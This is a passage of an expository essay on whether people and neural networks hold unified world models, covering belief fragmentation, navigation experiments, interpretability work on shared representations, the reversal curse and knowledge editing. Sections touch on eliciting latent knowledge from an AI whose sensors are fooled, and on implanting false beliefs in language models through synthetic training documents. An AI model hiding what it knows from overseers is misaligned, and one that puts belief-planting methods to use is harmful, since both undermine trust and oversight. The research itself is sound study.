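*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a different kind of failure. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name.

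It is hard to describe Jack with a simple list of his beliefs. If the list includes the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if it doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo instead use an access table, which gives the information available to a person in each kind of situation:

| What Jack has to do | What he can use |
|---|---|
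| Give the apartment, when he hears the name | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Give the name, when he hears the apartment | Nothing relevant |

Their other example is the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt". Most people who struggle with it already know that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it. Elga and Rayo suggest that when these people find the answer, information they already had becomes available for a new purpose, and they learn nothing new about English.

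These cases don't show that people have several separate stores of information. A printed phone book contains every number in town, but finding the owner of a given number means reading through the listings one by one. A "reverse" phone book has the same listings in order of number. Jack's memory may likewise hold a single record that he can look up only by name. Elga and Rayo say that the rows of an access table needn't correspond to parts of the mind. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* goes further and distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access. By contrast, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue in *The Fragmentation of Belief* that a complete account of the mind has to address how it stores information.

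An access table with a separate row for every situation could fit any behaviour, and it would be no more informative than the collection of 2,000 specialists that satisfies Richens and colleagues' theorem. Elga and Rayo therefore want tables with as few rows as a reasonably complete description allows.

Fragmentation also needn't be irrational. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga develop a theory of decision-making in which a person has a family of probability assignments, one for each kind of choice. On this theory, a rational person often has to reason in ways that make these assignments more unified, but doesn't have to know everything that follows from what they believe. By that standard, a capable agent would keep making its probability assignments more unified without ever fully unifying them.

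### Wormholes in a maze

Philosophers' examples show that fragmentation happens, but not how common it is. Psychologists have tested one kind of world model, the knowledge people use to find their way around. If this knowledge is a map, every place has a position in a single coordinate system, so all the distances and directions must be consistent with each other. The alternative is a labelled graph of places and the paths between them, with rough lengths for the paths and rough angles for the turns, which need not be consistent.

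In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues had people walk around a large room wearing headsets that showed a hedge maze containing eight objects. For one group, the maze had two invisible "wormholes". Walking through one moved a person 6 or 10 metres within the maze and turned them by 90 degrees, but the view changed so smoothly that nothing seemed to happen. Everyone also learned to walk to each object from a central home position along paths without wormholes, which gave them enough information to place all eight objects on an ordinary flat map.

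People learned the maze with wormholes about as easily as the ordinary one, and they took the shorter routes through the wormholes in 84% of trials. In another test, the maze vanished once they had reached one object, and they had to walk straight to where they remembered another. They were off by an average of 4 degrees in the ordinary maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze, where they veered toward where the object would have been if the wormhole's rotation were real.

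If someone has a single map, the direction from one object to another should be the exact opposite of the direction back. The two directions differed from exact opposites by an average of 9 degrees in the ordinary maze and 75 degrees in the wormhole maze. In a follow-up experiment with 11 people, objects near the wormholes switched places with their neighbours in two thirds of the comparisons.

Nobody in Warren and colleagues' first experiment with a wormhole maze noticed anything odd about the maze, and only one person did in the second. When asked to draw it, participants willingly drew flat maps, even though no flat map could be right unless its paths crossed. Warren and colleagues conclude that people navigate with a labelled graph.

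Other psychologists disagree. In *Metric information in cognitive maps*, Baumann and Mallot (2023) propose that people do have a flat map, distorted to fit the inconsistent distances and angles as well as possible. They tested this on data from a wormhole maze. A distorted map can be wrong about where everything is and still be consistent. In an abstract on the Psychonomic Society's website, a speaker also reports that people can build a single flat representation of a space with wormholes, and that they do so in several ways, such as by preserving distances or turning angles.

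*Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) reviews further evidence on both sides. In two studies of curved virtual spaces, people often pointed to objects as if the space were flat, even when they knew it wasn't. That suggests a strong tendency to force experience into one consistent layout. But in a study by Muryy and Glennerster, people in an ordinary maze tended to choose the shortest route, while people in mazes with wormholes relied more on remembering which turns had worked before, especially when there were more wormholes. People may build a map when that is easy and otherwise rely on local rules, as one would expect if pooling has drawbacks.

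The maze is unusual because its parts don't fit together in ordinary space, so the experiments can't show that people's knowledge of their own neighbourhoods is just as inconsistent. They do show that people can find their way efficiently using knowledge that contains large contradictions, without noticing them. All of Ruthenis's pressures apply to people, who plan far ahead, have limited memory, and live in a world where everything is connected. People seem to end up with a partly unified model that they make more consistent when they need to.

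### Safety proposals that rely on unity

How much unity matters for AI safety depends on what people want to do with the model. In a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI might represent the theft internally and still correctly predict that the video will look normal. They wanted to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the AI knows, not what a person watching the video would believe.

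This proposal needs sharing between the AI's predictions and its answers. If one part of the AI represents the theft but the reporter reads a different part, which represents an ordinary vault, an honest report will be false. Like Jack, the AI would be able to use a fact for one purpose but not for another. The proposal also needs consistency about the diamond, since an AI whose parts disagree has no single answer to report. It depends less on propagation, but if evidence of the thief never reaches the AI's representation of the diamond, the AI hasn't concluded that the diamond is gone, and the reporter has no such conclusion to reveal.

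Ruthenis thinks that complete access to an AI's world model would solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and make other plans possible. For example, people could find a concept they care about in the model, such as obedience or human values, and train the AI to pursue it. That requires sharing, because if the AI had several versions of "obedience", people might attach its goals to one that it doesn't use when it acts. Editing the model requires propagation, because otherwise the consequences of an error would remain after the error was corrected. Reading the model doesn't require consistency, and people might learn a lot from any contradictions they found.

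Model extraction depends the most on an AI having a unified model. Ruthenis suggests discarding everything in a dangerous AI except its world model, then training a new policy on the model or writing a search algorithm that uses it. This would lose any knowledge that the AI keeps in narrow rules. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis himself argues that training won't bypass an agent's early rules, because they contain knowledge that its explicit model lacks. Extraction therefore requires much stronger sharing of knowledge than his pooling argument supports.

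The new planner would also have to predict what would happen if things were different, and its predictions would be wrong wherever a change failed to propagate. Contradictions could be worse than ordinary mistakes, because a search for the best plan tends to find them. A planner could exploit a contradiction between two parts of a model much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited errors in its simulated game. Ruthenis's later plan for a standalone model has the same requirements but doesn't depend on agents becoming unified by themselves, because its designers would try to build the structure in. Richens and colleagues' extraction algorithm doesn't require sharing, but it recovers only what an agent's choices reveal.

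## Whether one representation serves many tasks

Researchers can test whether two tasks share a representation inside a network by taking the activations that represent a concept in one task and inserting them into the other. If the tasks share the representation, the inserted activations should have the same effect in both. Language models suit this test because they perform the same tasks in many languages. A model could use one representation of smallness for every language, or separate ones for English and Chinese.

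### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They broke the model's activity into features, many of which respond to something recognisable, and traced which features led to the answer. The model used much the same circuit for all three prompts. Some features represented smallness and others the idea of an opposite, while a separate group represented the language. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for all three.

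When the features for opposites were replaced with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model answered with a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Substituting features for heat, also from an English prompt, made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features made it answer the same question in a different language.

Features taken from an English prompt worked in a Chinese one, which is good evidence that the model uses some of the same features in both languages. But the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength, so these features probably weren't the whole representation.

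Three prompts are also a small sample, so the researchers translated paragraphs on many subjects and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. English still had some priority, since the shared features often had stronger direct effects on English words.

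*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other multilingual models: languages share representations in the middle layers, and a small set of late features helps select the language. It attributes some failures outside English to weaker features and to how models split words into tokens. A model that shares concepts between languages may still be unable to use a fact in one language that it learned in another.

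### One piece of arithmetic, many uses

The Anthropic researchers also studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and combining the two results gives 95. The second part uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The same feature was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped the model predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, since earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

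However, when Haiku was asked how it had added the numbers, it gave the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which didn't match the circuit that had produced the answer. One representation served several kinds of addition, but the model apparently couldn't use it to explain what it had done.

### A workspace inside Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes a much broader claim about shared representations. It draws on global workspace theory, the account of consciousness that Ruthenis cited from Stanislas Dehaene. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a common workspace that many specialised processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

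#### How they found it

They started with concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Suppose someone makes a small change to the activations at a middle layer. Calculus gives the approximate effect on the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over token positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

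Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same or a later token. The Jacobian lens multiplies a list of activations by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual final step to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

The lens assigns each token a direction in the activations. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of them. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

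#### What the interventions showed

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

To test whether the J-space had a special role, the researchers split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 6–7% of a representation's variation. Yet swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of equal strength in the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the remainder had no effect.

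The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so they should be expected to affect what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The same directions also matter when the model says something else, which is more informative. In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence.

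The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, though the training hadn't directly targeted that behaviour. Removing the concepts that training had added to the J-space mostly undid the improvement. This suggests that some representations serve both for talking about a principle and for acting on it, unlike Haiku's circuit for addition.

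A repost of Anthropic's summary, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, gives a simple example of one representation serving several tasks. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Gurnee and colleagues also found that J-space directions connect to the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, in both earlier and later layers, as we would expect if many circuits write to the J-space and read from it.

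#### How far the claim goes

Parts of the model can share information through the J-space, but much of what the model does bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense. When they asked for the next word, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the events had happened. The model could therefore use information about tense without putting it in the J-space. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

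A workspace also holds what the model is currently working with, while most of its knowledge is in its weights. Two unconnected circuits could each recognise France in a different kind of text and activate the same direction. Later layers would read one representation, but the knowledge behind it would still be split between the two circuits.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. Claude has no clearly separate input processors, its workspace operates within a single pass through the layers, and they don't know whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as in the brain. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache describe the finding as a "reportable subframe" within a band of intermediate layers. They were not entirely independent, since Anthropic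 revised its report partly in response to their questions.

### Separate places for separate things

Several tasks can use the same representation of a lamp even if it shares no space with the representation of a door. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a network arranges its representation of a world made of several parts in *Transformers learn factored representations*.

Suppose a room has a lamp, a door and a kettle, each with two possible states. Together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. A joint representation stores a probability for every combination. These must add up to 1, so it needs seven independent numbers. If learning about one object reveals nothing about the others, three numbers are enough: the probabilities that the lamp is on, that the door is open and that the kettle is hot. Multiplying them gives the probability of any combination. In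 general, for N parts with m states each,

joint representation: mᴺ − 1 dimensions

factored representation: N × (m − 1) dimensions

With ten two-state parts, the joint representation needs 1,023 dimensions and the factored one needs ten.

A network can represent each part of the world, such as a lamp or a door, in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. It can then update its estimate of the lamp's state without changing its estimate of the door's, and a later layer can read either estimate with a weighted sum.

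The factored form loses information when an observation links the parts. Suppose the lamp is on and the door is open with probability 0.5 each, independently. A message describes both correctly with probability 0.8, and otherwise names one of the four combinations at random. If the message says that the lamp is on and the door is open, Bayes' rule gives that combination a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three 0.05. The separate beliefs that the lamp is on and that the door is open are then 0.9 each. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives a probability of only 0.01 that the lamp is off and the door is closed, when it should be 0.05. The factored form has lost the fact that if the message is wrong about the lamp, it is more likely to be wrong about the door.

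#### What the networks learned

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens generated from five hidden sources running in parallel. At each step, a program combined the five outputs into one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so the separate outputs weren't visible in any individual token. A joint representation of the sources would vary in 242 dimensions, while a factored representation, which tracks each source separately, would vary in only 10.

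Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the main network's activations, compared with 11 after training. The five sources occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces, each with about two main dimensions. Results were similar in larger networks with room for the joint representation, and when the sources influenced one another in ways that still allowed exact factoring.

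The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs, as the unreliable message does. At every noise level, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions. At higher noise levels, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The networks seem to have a tendency to learn separate parts first, even when this makes their predictions worse.

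This kind of separation is compatible with a unified model, because a single model can represent different things in separate subspaces. But these networks had only one task, predicting the next token, so we can't tell from this experiment whether several tasks would use the same subspace. Shai and colleagues argue that large language models face even stronger pressure to factor, because they must represent much more in a limited number of dimensions. That is plausible, although their evidence comes from small networks and artificial data.

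### The same skull, drawn in two ways

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations instead of shared ones. A representation is fractured when the network has several disconnected mechanisms for one concept and uses them in different contexts. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other. For example, a network's counting would be fractured if it counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another, and entangled if the kind of object also interfered with the count. The paper's ideal is a "unified factored representation", which handles each regularity once and keeps independent things apart.

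Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed each user 15 images, the user chose favourites, and a program mutated the networks that drew them to make the next generation. Each network drew one image by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The finished image therefore showed the network's output for every input on the grid, and researchers could draw any neuron's activity in the same way.

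One Picbreeder network drew a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network into a layered one that did the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images looked identical.

The networks had very different internal representations. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and particular neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons showed a disorderly patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer, so it had apparently learned the two sides of the face separately.

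Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and the image usually still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and nearly always broke its symmetry. The published pictures are selected examples, but the researchers also released the full set.

An orderly representation spread across many neurons could look messy when examined one neuron at a time, so the researchers also tried other ways of combining neurons and changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still varied in meaningful ways.

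They suspect that the order of learning matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, so later changes could build on that symmetry. The trained network, by contrast, was trained directly on the finished image. When earlier researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular images as fixed targets, it also produced larger and more complicated networks, so gradient descent may not be the main cause.

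### Forgetting and regularity

Lehman and Stanley, who co-wrote the paper, followed it up with an experiment on catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned before. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes that much of this damage comes from fractured and entangled representations.

Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. A hand-built network can represent it as

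y = k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

with k = 1. Training the network on a steeper line for positive x raises k, which makes the left side steeper too. Training it back to the original line restores both sides. An ordinary trained network may reproduce the same V with many weights that affect both sides in unrelated ways, so repeated training on the right side can ruin the left.

Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks back and forth this way on only part of their inputs, then measured the error on the rest. The unified networks forgot substantially less, both on simple curves and on images from Picbreeder. Training new networks to imitate unified representations also reduced forgetting. The benefit depended on the changes fitting the network's existing structure. Even the hand-built network could break if the new slope differed too much from the old one.

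These results are evidence against entanglement more than evidence for sharing. Suppose a network used a separate weight for each side:

y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

Training on positive x would change a but not b, so the left side would remain intact through every cycle. This network would pass the test for forgetting even though its two sides share no parameter. To distinguish it from the first network, one would have to check the left side halfway through a cycle, when the right side is steeper. The left side would have changed too only in the network with a single k.

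The other follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), aims to produce better representations during ordinary training. It adds an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. The first network is trained both to do its own task and to make its activations easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. This encourages regular patterns, which are easier to compress. In a network trained this way to draw a butterfly, the activations followed the butterfly's symmetry much better than in an ordinary network.

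Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. Networks often memorise the training examples for such problems long before they can solve new ones, and researchers call the delayed improvement "grokking". The team compared their method with weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small. Adding the autoencoder to weight decay reduced the number of steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, the best reduction was more than a hundredfold. These figures include only the transformer's training steps, not the extra computation for training the autoencoder.

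However, activations can be regular without being shared across tasks. If a network held two exact copies of a representation, an autoencoder could easily reconstruct the second from the first. The method therefore discourages two messy versions of a representation much more than two identical ones.

### Fracture in small networks and sharing in large ones

The clearest evidence of fractured representations comes from tiny networks that each learned one image. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to expect less fracture in large language models, since the saving from a shared representation grows with the number of tasks that use it. Kumar and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that a network that had to draw two skulls, or trillions, might at some point learn that skulls are symmetrical. It might instead learn more separate ways of drawing them.

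For large models, the evidence comes mostly from behaviour and from other researchers' work. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

These failures suggest fractured representations, but they don't show which part of the model failed. GPT-3 might have had one mechanism for adding and passed it the wrong numbers when the sentence was about birds. The image generator might have represented "an extra thumb" correctly but been bad at drawing apes' hands. To show that a representation is fractured, researchers would need to find two mechanisms for the same thing and change one without affecting the other.

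Kumar and colleagues also cite Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 as evidence for their hypothesis, because it relies on heuristics instead of the standard method. But they define fracture as different mechanisms handling the same concept in different contexts. Haiku uses its two mechanisms together on the same sum, and at least one of them also helps with astronomical tables and journal citations, so that part of the arithmetic is shared across tasks.

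A strength of the evidence for sharing is that it comes from interventions on large models, but the methods used are more likely to find shared features than separate ones. The Anthropic researchers tested features they had selected for being active in several languages. The Jacobian lens averages over many contexts, so it emphasises what a representation does everywhere and tends to remove what it does in only one kind of text. If a model had a general representation of France and several others for special purposes, the lens would mostly find the general one. More than 90% of the variation in a typical concept's representation lies outside the J-space, and some of that variation could come from duplicate representations.

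Large language models share some representations across languages and tasks, and they seem to share more as they get larger. It is still unclear how much of their knowledge is shared. Common concepts probably are for the most part, while rarer ones are probably more fractured because there is less training data to connect them. Kumar and colleagues also expect fracture to be worst where data are sparse.

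### Why similar networks needn't be unified

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that different networks converge on similar representations of reality as they become more capable. Kumar and colleagues cite it as one source of the optimism they dispute. Their two skull networks show that identical outputs don't require similar representations, but networks that each draw a single image are a poor test of a hypothesis about large models trained on varied data.

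As with the similar Othello-playing models, convergence wouldn't show sharing within any one network. Researchers often measure similarity by checking whether two networks place the same items close together. Suppose one network represents each item by a list of activations z, and another stores two copies of that list, (z, z), for two different tasks. For any two items, with lists z and z′,

‖(z, z) − (z′, z′)‖² = 2 × ‖z − z′‖²

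Duplicating a representation doubles every squared distance between items, so each item keeps the same nearest neighbours. A measure based on neighbours would therefore not distinguish a network that uses one representation for two tasks from a network that has a separate copy for each. In the network with two copies, changing one would affect only the task that uses it.

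## Whether a fact learned in one place reaches the rest

Even a network with a single representation of Paris might learn a new fact about the city and use it to answer only one kind of question. To test for this, researchers teach a model a fact, or change one it already knows, and then ask about something that follows from it.

### Facts that work in one direction

The simplest consequence of a fact is the same fact the other way round. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that all kept the same order. Some facts always began with the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", and others always began with the description. The researchers then asked questions in both orders. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

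| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the question reversed the order and gave the description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts in both orders.

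GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for their child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him as her son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. Still, Llama-1 models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

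GPT-4 resembles Jack, who can tell you that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H but can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as GPT-3's. The models can easily deduce "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", but they fail when the fact is only in their weights, so the failure isn't due to an inability to do the logic.

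Berglund and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers store facts as one-way lookups. A simplified version shows why direction matters. Suppose two lists of activations, *a* and *b*, represent A and B, and suppose they have length 1 and are orthogonal. A layer can store "A is B" by adding this table to its weights:

W = b aᵀ

The layer correctly computes W a = b (aᵀa) = b when the input is *a*, but W b = b (aᵀb) = 0 when the input is *b*. Storing the reverse fact requires adding a bᵀ to W. But the loss on "A is B" measures only how well the network predicts B after A, so minimizing it by gradient descent does not directly require that addition.

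Other kinds of training do encourage a model to learn facts in both directions. On one set of reversed questions, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, which learns by filling in gaps with text visible on both sides, and 0% for Llama, which learns only to predict what comes next. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became far better at reversed questions. The researchers argue that ordinary training would not solve the problem even on the whole internet, because most facts appear rarely. Famous facts appear in both orders, so a current model may handle them well and still fail on obscure ones.

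A model may also fail to use a fact learned in one language when working in another, even if it has multilingual circuits. If the French and English names of a small town lead to different representations, the model won't be able to retrieve a fact stored under the French name when given the English one. Berglund and colleagues cite indirect evidence for this from Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how strongly particular training examples influence a model's output. Examples in the matching order had far more influence than reversed ones, and the effect extended to translation.

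### Changed facts and their consequences

If a footballer moves to another club, his teammates, his league and probably his home town change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a set of tests for these effects and found that prominent methods for editing a model's knowledge often failed to produce them. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome failed in this way.

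The editing methods themselves may cause such failures. Most of them make a small change to the weights that seem to hold one fact, and if the network can also recall the fact by another route, that route is left unchanged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) therefore compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief: stating the falsehood in a carefully written prompt, changing the model's weights with an editing method called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the falsehood were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

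One of their 24 false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one. For all but the most absurd false facts, both the prompts and the documents changed the answers to all three kinds of question. AlphaEdit often produced one consequence of the false fact and missed the others. The older finding that edits don't spread therefore partly reflects the use of small, targeted edits.

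The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the documents, because another language model wrote them from a description of a world where the false fact was true, and that description already included some of the fact's consequences. The model being trained may have read about a consequence instead of working it out. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents spread a belief much better than paraphrases of the description did. But training on a false fact could also affect beliefs about quite distant topics. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

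The false belief that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, carried over to one task but not another. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong. More plausible beliefs held up better, and the document-trained models usually defended them when another model pointed out contradictions.

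Models gave up beliefs from a prompt much more easily. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen these beliefs by training a model on synthetic documents, each with the relevant fact in the prompt, so that it would learn to treat facts in the prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the belief more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact. A prompt can evidently affect a wide range of answers without replacing what the weights contain.

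### Piecing together scattered facts

In all these experiments, the fact was stated outright. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could reach a conclusion that no training document contained. They fine-tuned language models on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. A single distance leaves a circle of possible locations, but a few together determine where the city is. For example, Paris is the only city about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid.

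The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. In other tests, models trained on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could define the function connecting them and compute its inverse.

A network can infer from distances that an unnamed city is Paris, yet fail to reverse a simple sentence. A plausible explanation is that every document about the city contains the same label for it, so all the updates can adjust that label's representation. The easiest way to get every distance right is to make this representation resemble that of Paris, and whatever the network can already look up about Paris then becomes available from the label too. Reversing a sentence would require a lookup in a direction that training never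 rewarded.

### Two lookups in one pass

Some questions require using one fact to find another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always putting the two facts in separate documents. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included 450 worked examples about other people, so that the models could learn to combine such facts.

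The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered the combined questions well if they could first write the intermediate answer, "Hay". When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Two of the models gave the right city no more probability than a city picked at random from the test answers.

The order of the layers could explain this. In one pass, information moves through the layers in one direction, and research on model editing suggests that a network stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the marriage is in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the network finds Hay only after passing the layer that could have used the name. If each fact were stored in one random place, the order would be right about half the time, rising to five times in six if each had copies in two random places.

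Balesni and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy is at chance, far below one half, so order can't be the only problem. They also tested this directly by training only the lower layers on marriages and only the middle layers on birthplaces, and the model still failed.

They suggest instead that the network learns "Hay" in two roles that don't fit together, as the answer to a question about Russ and as the start of a question about birthplaces. In the simplified picture, the two facts are

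W₁ = b_out aᵀ (Russ is married to Hay)

W₂ = c b_inᵀ (Hay was born in Showing)

and looking up one after the other gives

W₂ W₁ a = (b_inᵀ b_out) c

If the two versions of Hay are orthogonal, the bracket is zero and the network never produces Showing, even when the layers are in the right order. Writing out the name solves both problems, because "Hay" then enters the network as a word at the first layer.

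#### When the middle fact is familiar

A network can combine facts more easily when it has already learned about the thing that links them. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Across many such questions, the model was right about 20% of the time. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored around 64% if it had always combined them correctly. This partial success can't be memorisation, because the invented people had never appeared anywhere else.

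In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled what small networks had seen by training them from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A network that recalled 97% of the single facts correctly answered about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as "When was X's friend born?" Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy for those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2%. Text that always named the friend didn't help on its own.

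Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks learned associations about particular people and no general way of combining facts. This may be consistent with the Scala result, even though the invented people there had never appeared in combined text either. Scala itself had surely appeared in a lot of text that mentions it only indirectly. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, the friends of the unexposed people were unexposed too. Combining facts may therefore depend on whether the network has practised using the middle item without seeing its name.

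This could also help explain why results vary so much between subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined known facts in about 80% of cases when the item linking them was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

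Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced a successful case inside the network. When the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Balesni and colleagues note that such two-step circuits exist alongside shortcuts, in this case a direct link from Dallas to Austin. If Texas moved its capital and someone updated only what the model had learned about Texas's capital, the shortcut would still favour "Austin".

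#### Newer models

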